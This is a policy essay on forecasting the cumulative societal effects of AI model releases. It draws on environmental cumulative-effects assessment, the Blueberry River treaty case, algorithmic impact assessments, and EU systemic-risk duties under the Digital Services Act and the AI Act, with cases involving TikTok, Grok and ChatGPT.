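The most useful forecast before release may be how well existing detectors will recognize the new model's output. A developer can run the main detectors on that output and publish their sensitivity. Suppose a quarter of web pages are machine-made and a detector's sensitivity falls from 72% to 50% when people switch to the new model. With a specificity of 99%, the apparent share of machine-made pages drops from about 19% to 13%, although the real share hasn't changed. Researchers would then report that machine-made pages were becoming less common, unless they knew the new sensitivity and could correct for it.

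A developer can also measure how often the model makes mistakes in the kinds of text people publish, such as health articles and product reviews, and compare the rate with that of human-written articles on the same subjects. To test the search loop, the developer can plant false pages in a private copy of the web and count how often the model repeats their claims, with and without a correction available.

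Effects on knowledge sources are harder to forecast, but studies of Stack Overflow and Wikipedia found greater losses where ChatGPT could replace the source, which suggests where to look. A developer could take recent questions from fifty specialist forums and have experienced members compare the model's answers with the best human ones. The forums where the new model has caught up with those human answers since the last release are the most likely to lose contributors next. The comparison would rank forums by risk without giving percentages, and a forum could still keep its contributors if its members come mainly for each other's company.

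Nobody can forecast the machine-made share from tests of the model alone. It depends on how many people will publish what the model writes, which depends on the model's price, how search engines rank such pages and what competing models offer. A developer could at least project a range from the previous model's use and register it before release. Surveys a year later would show how accurate the projection was.

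## What environmental impact assessment shows about cumulative effects

A company that wants to drill another gas well in a valley already full of them has much the same forecasting problem as an AI developer, because the harm depends less on the new well than on what other companies have drilled and are about to drill. Environmental law is the oldest legal attempt to assess such harm before anyone approves a project that adds to it.

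Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the likely environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or permit them. *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), quotes regulations from 1979 that required agencies to add a project's effects to those of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. Specialists call this cumulative effects assessment. The regulations described how such effects can be "individually minor but collectively significant", a description that also fits the planning board's 40,000 letters.

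### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn coined the phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. His example was Ithaca, New York, where most people would have liked to keep their passenger trains but chose the car, the bus or the plane so often that the town lost its service. Odum (1982) applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, people converted hundreds of small tracts of coastal marsh in Connecticut and Massachusetts to other uses, and almost half of the marshland disappeared without anyone having planned it. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked, though he cited no survey.

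Damage to the marshes accumulated through many people's separate choices about individual tracts, and nobody decided how much marsh the coast should have. Similarly, a company decides whether to release a model, but no one decides how much of a county's correspondence should be machine-written.

### The assessment, step by step

Cumulative effects assessment is meant to put that missing question in front of someone. It starts from a valued component, which is something people want to protect, such as a river's water quality or a herd of caribou. Countries organise the work differently, but IAIA condenses it into six steps. Suppose a company wants to build a road and some wells in a caribou range of 10,000 square kilometres:

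1. Choose the valued components and estimate the project's own effect on each. The road and wells would disturb 10 square kilometres of the range.
2. Set boundaries in space and time, and list the other activities inside them. The assessor studies the herd's whole range instead of the company's lease, and includes logging, other companies' wells and anything likely to follow in the next 20 years.
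3. Establish the baseline and the trend. Industry had disturbed 500 square kilometres by 1980 and has disturbed 3,000 today.
4. Combine the effects. Other planned projects would disturb 600 square kilometres, so the total would reach 3,610.
5. Judge whether the total is significant. It comes to 36% of the range, and the limit is 35%.
6. Reduce the harm and monitor the result. The companies might share roads, and officials count the caribou and tighten the rules if the herd keeps shrinking.

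This example applies a real limit to an invented range and company. According to the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Canada's environment department wants at least 65% of a boreal caribou range left undisturbed. At 65%, a herd has only a 60% chance of sustaining itself. So the limit depends on both biology and how much risk officials will accept.

Step four assumes that disturbances simply add up. *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Noble, 2010) lists other possibilities. Each new disturbance may do more damage than the one before, or the damage may appear only past a threshold, as with the forum's backlog. Different activities in one region can also combine to cause an unexpected change. An assessor who doesn't know which pattern applies can still report the direction of the trend, which IAIA considers useful in itself.

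### Why each project looks insignificant

The example's result depends on what the assessor divides by. Ten square kilometres is 0.1% of the range, and a reviewer who ignores anything below 1% will approve the project and the next fifty like it. It looks different as a share of the room left before the limit:

| Already disturbed (km²) | Project as a share of the range | Project as a share of the room left |
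| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 3,400 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3,490 | 0.1% | 100% |

Only the last column shows that the limit is near, and an assessor needs both the limit and the current total to calculate it. Assessors reviewing individual projects often have neither. Noble describes an area of about 1,940 square kilometres in southwest Saskatchewan with rare dunes and prairie, about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five of the well proposals went through a full environmental assessment. All five found no significant impact, and none discussed cumulative effects.

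Most small projects get a brief review or none. When Noble wrote, about 99% of Canadian federal assessments were screenings, the most basic kind. In Yukon, assessors completed 3,060 assessments of smaller projects and seven of large ones between 2005 and 2020. YESAB, the board responsible for them, considers cumulative effects when it judges how serious a project's own effects are. But it cannot base a recommendation for or against a project directly on a separate finding about cumulative effects.

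These proportions are reasonable in themselves, because a board with limited staff should spend more time on a mine than on a culvert. But a small project escapes close study because it is small, and its size is a poor guide to how much of the environment's remaining capacity to absorb harm it will use. An AI developer that assessed minor model updates less closely than major ones would be acting just as sensibly and would run the same risk.

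Noble also blames incentives. The company proposing a project usually carries out the assessment, and because it wants approval, it studies cumulative effects only as far as approval requires. It may also lack the information it needs. The company behind the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta had to assess the combined effects of all land uses in its region, but it had no formal way to get data from the other users and relied on their goodwill. An AI developer would be in a similar position, since it cannot see its competitors' conversation logs or release plans.

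Noble's criticism of the practice may be overstated or out of date, since he co-wrote some of the critical reviews he cites and Canada has replaced its federal assessment law twice since he wrote. But others reached similar conclusions. Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued in 2006 that continuing the kind of assessment then in use might do more harm than good. In 2015, British Columbia's auditor general found that the province's forests ministry was not effectively considering cumulative effects in its decisions. These criticisms are mostly about how agencies use the method, rather than its six steps.

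### Assessing a region and limiting the total

Noble proposes assessing the region before individual projects. In a regional strategic assessment, a government compares several possible futures for an area, such as rapid drilling, slow drilling and no drilling in the dunes. It then chooses one and sets limits on the amount or pace of development. A reviewer can then check a single well against those limits instead of studying the whole region again.

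In a land-use plan for Yukon's Dawson region, the chapter *3.7 Assessment* compares two indicators with thresholds for each unit of land: the area of disturbed surface and the density of linear features, such as roads. When a company restores land, the area comes off the total, which gives companies a reason to repair old damage.

US water law goes further and divides a limit among polluters. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, when a river or lake is too polluted to meet its standard, the state must calculate how much of the pollutant the water can receive and still meet it. The result is a total maximum daily load:

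total load = shares for permitted sources + shares for diffuse sources + a margin of safety.

Pollution comes from permitted sources, such as factories and sewage works, and from diffuse sources, such as farm runoff. In 2010, the EPA limited the nitrogen entering Chesapeake Bay to 185.9 million pounds a year, about a quarter less than the bay was receiving, and divided that limit among six states and the District of Columbia.

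The same arithmetic would work for the programmers' forum, whose volunteers can check 300 answers a day on top of those that people write. If the forum keeps 20 of these in reserve, 280 remain for machine-written answers, or 70 for each of four chatbots. If a fifth chatbot arrives, each share falls to 56. A developer that exceeded its share could no longer excuse itself by saying that the other chatbots would have overwhelmed the volunteers anyway, because the limit applies to its own answers, however many the others produce.

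Load limits have worked much better for sources that need a permit than for diffuse ones. In a 2013 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, state officials reported that 83% of the limits had achieved their targets for permitted sources, but only 20% had for diffuse sources. Regulators can enforce a permit against a factory, but federal law gives them little direct power over rain running off a field. A limit on machine-made text would probably fail first with open-weight models, because models on thousands of private computers resemble the fields, while a chatbot on a company's servers resembles the factory.

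### The Blueberry River case

Many permitted projects can together break the law even if none does so alone. A British Columbia court reached this conclusion in 2021 in a case brought by the Blueberry River First Nations, whose ancestors joined a treaty with the Crown in 1900. The Crown had promised that they would be as free to hunt, trap and fish as if they had never signed. The treaty also let the government take land for purposes such as mining and lumbering.

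According to Hamilton and Ettinger (2021), in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*, the province used that power between 2012 and 2016 alone to license more than 2,600 wells in the territory and authorise about 2,600 kilometres of roads and 9,400 kilometres of seismic lines, the cleared strips that companies use to search for gas. Canada's highest court had earlier ruled that taking land infringed a treaty right only if no meaningful right remained. Hamilton and Ettinger explain that this made a case against any one project practically impossible to win, because no single well would destroy the right. Blueberry River therefore sued over the combined effect of the projects.

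After a 160-day trial, Justice Emily Burke accepted that 85% of the claim area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance and 91% within 500 metres. Because these figures include land near each disturbance, they make the damage look larger than the area companies had cleared. A road ten metres wide and a kilometre long covers one hectare, but about 51 hectares lie within 250 metres of it. The province argued that the data overstated the disturbance and did not show whether people could still hunt on the land, which it said was possible in a clearcut, for example. The judge accepted the data partly because the province's own witnesses had called them the best available. She also relied on evidence about wildlife and on testimony from Blueberry members about where they could no longer hunt.

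The Supreme Court of British Columbia then examined how the province had missed this for so long. One office sold the rights to drill and another issued the permits, and each believed the other was paying more attention to cumulative effects than it actually was. When disturbance passed one of the permit office's trigger levels, the only consequence was more reporting. The province had promised assessments of four values by 2015, but by the summer of 2020 it had finished only the one on grizzly bears, and its framework set no limits on development. A provincial watchdog had warned in 2011 that even if someone found a problem there was "no one to tell", because no official was responsible for deciding whether another well would be too many.

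AI evaluation could easily develop the same gap. If developers leave effects on society to public bodies, and those bodies assume that developers tested for them before release, nobody will assess the cumulative effects, even if each side does its own job properly.

Justice Burke ruled that the province had breached the treaty and could not keep authorising activities that infringed it. She suspended that part of the ruling for six months so the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal. In January 2023 it agreed to limit total new disturbance from oil and gas in the claim area to 750 hectares a year, a restriction the community could not have won by challenging a single well.

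The plaintiffs won without proving which company had driven away the caribou, because they sued the government that had authorised all of the development. The treaty also gave the court a standard to apply, and the two sides had helped to build a shared set of data. No government authorises AI releases in this way, so people who suffer a cumulative harm from chatbots have no equivalent defendant. A licensing system for AI models would create one.

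### Narrower reviews in the United States

While the Canadian court was extending the idea, the United States began to narrow it. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court decided a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not fully studying the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The justices reversed that decision 8–0, holding that NEPA does not require an agency to consider the effects of other projects separate in time or place from the one under review (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Courts must also defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025).

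The ruling did not abolish cumulative effects assessment, because it concerned drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, not wells that would exist anyway. But a cumulative effects assessment differs from an ordinary one by including separate projects. Agencies may still look more widely, and the same deference should protect agencies that do.

The majority reasonably complained that opponents use NEPA to stop or delay construction. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of NEPA's Analysis* (2025) quotes the majority calling the law "a blunt and haphazard tool" for doing so. "All other foreseeable actions" has no natural limit, so an opponent can always name one more that the assessor left out. The delays also affect clean energy, including wind farms like the one in the planning board's county. Noble blames the delays instead on planning systems that don't use an assessment's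 findings.

The Council on Environmental Quality has also withdrawn its regulations, which had spelled out the duty to consider cumulative effects more than the law itself did. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the withdrawal in January 2026, after it began in February 2025. The law, as amended in 2023, requires agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable effects", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*. Individual agencies and the courts now largely decide whether that phrase includes cumulative effects. Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that agencies were still bound by their own NEPA rules, many of them decades old.

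Congress has since gone further, passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026. The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) presents the act as a landmark reform of permitting. Common Dreams' *Death Sentence for Our Planet* (2026) reports that 46 House Democrats voted for it and that President Trump was expected to sign it. Huntington's *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (2026) reports that tribes had objected that the bill removed requirements to consult them.

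In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo written a month before the final vote, Bookbinder (2026) says the bill would exempt more projects from review and let state or tribal reviews replace federal ones. It would also cut the time people have to sue over a review from six years to 150 days. He concedes that the bill would improve policy on power lines and make renewable energy easier to permit. If the final text kept the exemptions he describes, more small projects will go unassessed, which is the weakness Noble found in Canada.

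A duty to assess cumulative effects can evidently last for more than 40 years and still depend on a regulation that one office can withdraw. It would be better to put a similar duty for AI in a statute.

### A worked sketch for one AI release

The planning board is about the easiest case for this method, because a county has borders, files and a known number of staff. Suppose a developer is about to release a new chatbot and wants to know how it will affect consultations like the one on the wind farm. The figures in the table are invented.

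| Element | In the county | Where the figure could come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valued component | The board's ability to learn what residents think | The board and residents |
| Indicator | Letters per disputed proposal | County files |
| Baseline | 200 in 2019, 380 now | County files |
| This release | 40 more | Use of the previous model, plus a trial |
| Other sources | 100 more from two competitors' releases this year | The competitors or a regulator |
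| Threshold | 500, the most that staff can read properly | Records of old form-letter campaigns |

The release alone would bring the number of letters to 420, well under the threshold. Each competitor, counting only its own 50 extra letters, would calculate a total of 430. Each of the three releases would pass a separate review, but together they would bring the total to 520.

The developer might find the threshold in the files of several counties, which could show how many form letters it took before staff stopped summarising them one by one. Competitors' figures are harder to get, for the same reason that the Cheviot mine could not get its neighbours' data. The developer's forecast for its own release is also weak. If the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 120, the total could be anywhere from 490 to 600, so the developer cannot be certain that the county will pass its limit. It can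 say that the county has little room left, which no test of the chatbot's letters would have revealed.

The developer should measure how similar the letters are as well as how many there are, because 500 letters about different farms and views are more useful to the board than 300 that make the same three points. Neither measure would show that the board member dismissed the engineer's letter as machine-made.

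A developer could not do this for all of the roughly 3,100 counties in the United States, but it could study thirty. The remedies would vary, but the chatbot could, for example, ask residents what they have seen for themselves before it drafts anything, which would make the letters more varied and probably fewer. The developer could also compare its forecast with the number of letters that arrived six months later.

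### Algorithmic impact assessments

Lawmakers and scholars have adapted environmental assessment to software, though mostly the part that deals with single projects. In 2017 the law scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that police forces publish impact statements, modelled on NEPA's, before they adopt software that predicts crime. Canada requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score puts the system in one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels.

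Such an assessment can catch a benefits system that treats one group unfairly. But it covers only one system and the people that system affects, and it has no step like the one where an environmental assessor lists everyone else's activities. If 200 employers each used the kind of ranking software Bogen worries about, each could truthfully report a small effect, and none of their assessments would show that some people can't find work anywhere.

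Selbst's 2021 paper *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* gives the assessments two aims: to make companies think about social harm early, and to leave a record that policymakers can learn from. Regulators depend on knowledge that only the companies have, so the companies will have considerable discretion, and their wish to make money and avoid liability will interfere with the first aim. Selbst is more hopeful about the second because even patchy records are useful. That seems right for cumulative harm too. If every developer filed a forecast of how people would use its next model, a regulator could add up the forecasts even if no developer had thought about the total.

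Emanuel Moss, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues made a different criticism the same year in *Assembling Accountability*. They argue that an "impact" is what an institution chooses to measure as a proxy for the harm people suffer. It can be a poor proxy, especially if the organisation under assessment picks whatever is easiest to count. The province made a version of this objection in the Blueberry River case when it said that distance from a road was not the same as being unable to hunt. Moss, Metcalf and colleagues want the people affected to help decide what counts as an impact. In the county, residents might say they care less about how many letters arrive than about whether anyone answers theirs.

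### Where the comparison with land and water fails

Nobody has an indicator for a healthy information ecosystem comparable to undisturbed habitat for caribou. Biologists could set the 65% figure because they could compare the survival of many herds in damaged and undamaged ranges. Researchers have far fewer information ecosystems to compare and don't agree on what it would mean for one to survive. More trust, the obvious candidate, is not always better, because some doubt is justified. Protecting particular institutions whose work people can observe, such as a forum or a planning board, is more practical, but an assessor could find all of them healthy and miss damage to something that wasn't on the list.

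Information also has no fixed territory. An assessor can map the area that drains into a lake, but false claims about a video of one country's prime minister can come from anywhere. Language could serve as a rough boundary in some cases. An assessor could treat the Icelandic-language web somewhat like a watershed, because few people outside Iceland write for it. This wouldn't work for English, which people write in many countries.

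The most serious difference is that a limit on letters would restrict speech. Regulators can refuse a company's next well when a range reaches its limit. But if the county's limit is 500 letters, the resident who writes the 501st has as much right to send it as the resident who wrote the first. The US Constitution protects both free speech and the right to petition the government. In the Blueberry River case, the treaty right belonged to the people who suffered the harm, whereas here the people whose letters add to the harm have rights too. A limit would also be easy to abuse, since officials who disliked criticism could block it by claiming that the limit had been reached.

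Rules against fake accounts or thousands of automated submissions from one sender are easier to defend, but they would not have stopped the 40,000 letters, which came from real residents. Increasing the number of letters the institution can handle avoids rationing speech. If the county received the forecast of 520 letters before the release, it could hire a part-time reader. County taxpayers would then pay for a burden that three developers had created, unless someone made the developers share the cost.

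## Legal duties to assess society-wide risks of platforms and chatbots

European Union law requires some companies to assess the harm they may do to society as a whole, though no government licenses chatbots the way British Columbia licensed gas wells. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, puts this duty on the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act of 2024 puts a similar one on developers of the most capable AI models. Both laws call such harm "systemic risk" and require companies to do some of the assessment before a release.

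### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them with help from national regulators. A company with a service of that size has to:

1. assess every year the systemic risks that come from the service's design, its functioning and the way people use it;
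2. carry out a further assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks;
3. take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks;
4. pay for an independent audit every year;
5. give approved outside researchers access to data.

Prighter's *Article 34 Risk assessment*, a copy of the legal text, lists four groups of risk. The first is the spread of illegal content, and it is the only one that requires a law to have been broken. The second is harm to fundamental rights, including a free and varied press. The third is harm to civic discourse, elections and public security. The fourth is gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and users' well-being. The article covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

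On paper, this duty covers the planning board's letters. If the county were in Bavaria and the chatbot had enough users, its developer would have to consider whether 40,000 lawful letters damage civic discourse, even if no single letter did harm. But each company assesses only its own services, so if the residents had used five chatbots, no assessment would cover all the letters. The law also doesn't define civic discourse or set a threshold for unacceptable damage to it.

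### One risk, from TikTok's report to the regulator

The best example of the process is the "rabbit hole", in which a feed shows someone more and more videos on one subject because they watched the last few. Isola (2026) traces this risk through TikTok's 2025 assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok calls such runs of videos "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that they can harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. TikTok therefore identified a cumulative harm in the sense used here.

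TikTok then rated the risk as part of a wider category that also included long sessions, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the whole category as medium-high in severity and likely to occur, with a medium risk remaining after its countermeasures. The main countermeasure is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of similar videos. The report gives no figure for how many similar videos in a row are too many. As evidence for the medium rating, it cites removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these removals are the wrong measure, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove.

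The next stage is the audit. Auditors gave TikTok and 18 other services a negative overall opinion in the round covering 2024 and 2025, according to figures from the accounting firm KPMG. Almost every large service gets one (see below), so TikTok's negative opinion is weak evidence about rabbit holes.

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. On November 6, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that the company had not properly assessed the rabbit-hole risk or done enough about it. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including diet trends that look harmless one at a time. They concluded that dispersion didn't work, that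 refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

This shows that a regulator can build a case on harm from acceptable outputs. It is a weaker model for measurement, because outsiders can't check the Commission's test methods, which are kept secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The finding could lead to a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's worldwide annual revenue, though the company can still contest it. The investigation came years after TikTok released the feed, and it concerned harm to individual viewers, which is easier to establish than harm to a society's public debate.

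### Assessments before a launch

The duty closest to a pre-deployment evaluation is the second on the list. Its first serious test was TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points they could exchange for rewards such as gift cards. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, the Commission was worried about addiction among children and on April 17 gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok didn't comply, and five days later the Commission opened proceedings.

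TikTok then suspended the rewards. It had not carried out the required assessment before the launch, according to the Observatory's later report, *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*. On August 5, TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently and not launch a substitute became legally binding, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). This was 105 days after proceedings opened.

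That is fast, and the Commission could act because a document was missing, without showing that the rewards had made anyone addicted. However, the rewards programme was a small, separate feature that TikTok could easily give up. Because it did, nobody learned what a satisfactory assessment would have contained.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users had X's chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On January 26, 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* that it would examine whether X had assessed these risks and whether it had submitted the required report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the case depends on whether X could have foreseen the harm. X could have, since sexual deepfakes were already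 a well-known use of image generators.

As of December 3, 2026, the Commission had not decided the case. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, finds that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. The reports did cover child sexual abuse material, and one rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system" that the law also covers, so X had no right to leave it out.

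The Grok images were individually illegal, and an ordinary test of outputs could have caught them. But the case also exposes a gap in the assessment procedure. If a company can decide that a chatbot used across its platform is outside the assessment, it can also exclude a slow loss of trust, which is much easier to overlook.

### What the assessments contain

Two pressure groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), in *From First to Second Iteration*, examined what the companies wrote about elections and civic discourse in the reports published in November 2025. They used four benchmarks:

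- **Design:** whether the company examines how its own ranking, recommendations and payments to creators contribute to the risk.
- **Breadth:** whether it treats civic discourse as something that continues between elections and includes lawful but harmful trends, such as polarisation.
- **Effectiveness:** whether an outsider could tell if the countermeasures work.
- **Governance:** whether the report shows who did the assessment, with what resources, and whether outside advice changed anything.

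The ratings run from very weak through weak, limited and strong to very strong.

| Company | Design | Breadth | Effectiveness | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

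No company received a "strong" rating. In their reports, the companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts, and treated their platforms as neutral tools that such people misuse. A company that takes this view will look for individual posts and accounts to blame, so it will tend to miss harms that no single post or account causes. Testing AI outputs one at a time has the same main weakness.

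The column on effectiveness is the most important for measurement. The two groups found no baselines, measures of exposure or counterfactual analysis. For dispersion, a useful report might state (with invented numbers) that 12% of TikTok's users saw a run of ten similar videos on a given day before the change (the baseline), that 8% do now (the measure of exposure), and that 11% would have done so without the change (the counterfactual). Together these figures would show that dispersion reduced the share by three percentage points, and that the share would have fallen by one point anyway.

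The ratings are judgements by two organisations that campaign for stronger rules, and they cover only the text of the reports. X's totals are as good as any other company's, and the groups praise its report as clear and well structured, although it left out Grok. Other readers have also noticed the lack of evidence. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit that works on civil society law, found that TikTok rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as medium without giving its analysis. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that TikTok's report had eight pages on elections and civic discourse. After reports that TikTok had amplified one candidate, Romania's constitutional court annulled an election, and the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok managed risks to elections.

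Companies often have better evidence than they publish. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared the European assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. The documents showed that Meta and TikTok had studied how recommendations and notifications prolong use, whereas their European reports dealt mainly with harmful content. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional feature that reminded them to take a break. A report that only listed this feature as a countermeasure would have been accurate but misleading. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, TikTok had withheld some of its protections against repetitive content from about 10% of its users, which gave it the control group that a counterfactual estimate requires.

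Writing the report every year doesn't guarantee improvement either. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of assessing the risk of scam advertisements badly (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk in its first report, and it remained largely unchanged through the next three.

### What the auditors conclude

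An auditor must give a service a negative overall opinion after reaching a negative conclusion on even one obligation, so a negative opinion does not necessarily mean that the company failed badly. Google reports that its five audited services complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%, and quotes this rule to explain why that was not enough to avoid a negative opinion.

Those services had about 70 obligations each. If a careful company had an independent 99% chance of passing each one, it would pass all 70 only about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ = 0.49). Compact (2026), a professional journal on auditing and technology, reports that every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion in the first round. Of the 23 services in KPMG's figures for the second round, 19 got a negative opinion, the adult site Stripchat got a positive one, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments.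 The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because of the number of investigations in progress.

The auditors' conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. Between the two rounds, the positive share rose from 72% to 79% and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. This suggests that companies are getting better at complying, but compliance involves following procedures as well as reducing harm. An auditor can reasonably confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment, consulted experts and appointed a compliance officer, but has much less evidence for judging whether "medium" was the right rating for damage to civic discourse.

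The auditors' independence is also limited, because the companies choose and pay them. The companies also supply benchmarks for their own compliance, on which the auditor may comment, according to the legal definitions at Eurlexa. Even so, Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* judged the first audits more useful on average than the assessments, because the audits went through the companies' conduct article by article.

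### A European overview without standards

A yearly report required by the law could in principle assess all the services together, which no company's assessment does. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings national regulators together, must publish it with the Commission, covering the most prominent systemic risks and the best practices for reducing them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second report on July 1, drawing on assessments of 25 platforms and search engines. As in the first report, the Board declined to call any practice "best" or even "good", and it warned readers not to treat the report as guidance on how to comply. It expects to identify best practices in later editions.

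There are reasons to wait before setting a standard for these assessments. The Commission is still investigating many of these companies, a company could cite the Board's praise for a measure in its defence, and the regulators have only a few years' experience. But without a standard, a company can't know how good its assessment has to be, and Liberties and its partner suspect that companies will take the Board's caution as a sign that small improvements are enough.

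The more serious problem is that the first report lists what each company considers risky but doesn't add up the companies' effects. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the report, calls it largely a descriptive compilation. The Board would be well placed to add up the effects, since it can see every company's report and works with the only authority that can demand the missing data.

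Outside researchers could do some of this work instead. Approved researchers may request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, and others may collect what is publicly visible. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, is using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Progress is slow, though. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

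### ChatGPT comes under the rules

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which made it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web.

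The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the new duties. OpenAI was therefore not yet required to have completed any assessment under these rules at the start of December 2026. News outlets gave different dates for the start of the duties. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported the end of November, and PPC Land reported the end of December.

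It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are search users and that many conversations involve no search. They see a good argument that the chat function is a "related system" and so belongs in the assessment, but nobody has decided this yet. A resident who asks ChatGPT to look up the wind farm is using the search engine, but one who pastes in notes and asks for a letter may not be. If the second use falls outside the rules, so do most of the planning board's 40,000 letters.

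It is also unclear whether releasing a new model counts as a launch. OpenAI will have to assess a new feature in advance if it is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. A new model could meet that test even if the website looks the same, since the model determines what people read. MediaLaws argues that companies should reassess the risks when they significantly update an AI system. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will have a legal duty to assess a new model's effects on European public debate before releasing it in ChatGPT. That would be the closest any rule has come to a compulsory release test for the harms discussed here.

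In the first such assessment, OpenAI could report several of the measurements already described, such as how similar the model's answers are across users, how well people tell its images from real ones, and which news sites it cites and how often. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the news citations to matter because the law lists media pluralism among the rights at stake.

If past cases are a guide, enforcement will be slow at first. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risk from illegal products. At that pace, a first fine over ChatGPT's assessment would come in August 2028, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

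### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to models rather than services, so it can apply before a model has any users. A general-purpose model falls under the Act's strictest rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

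The law's definition of systemic risk includes effects on "society as a whole", but the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The definition therefore fits weapons better than the letters, which much weaker models can also write well.

The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes, freedom of expression and public mental health. A company can skip a full assessment of these if it concludes that none is systemic for its model.

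Harmful manipulation is therefore the only society-wide effect on beliefs that every signatory must assess in full. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns address this kind of risk. The definition would not easily cover a chatbot that gives everyone the same two fair paragraphs about a tax, because no one is deliberately distorting behaviour or beliefs.

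| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Services with 45 million monthly users in the EU | The most capable general-purpose models |
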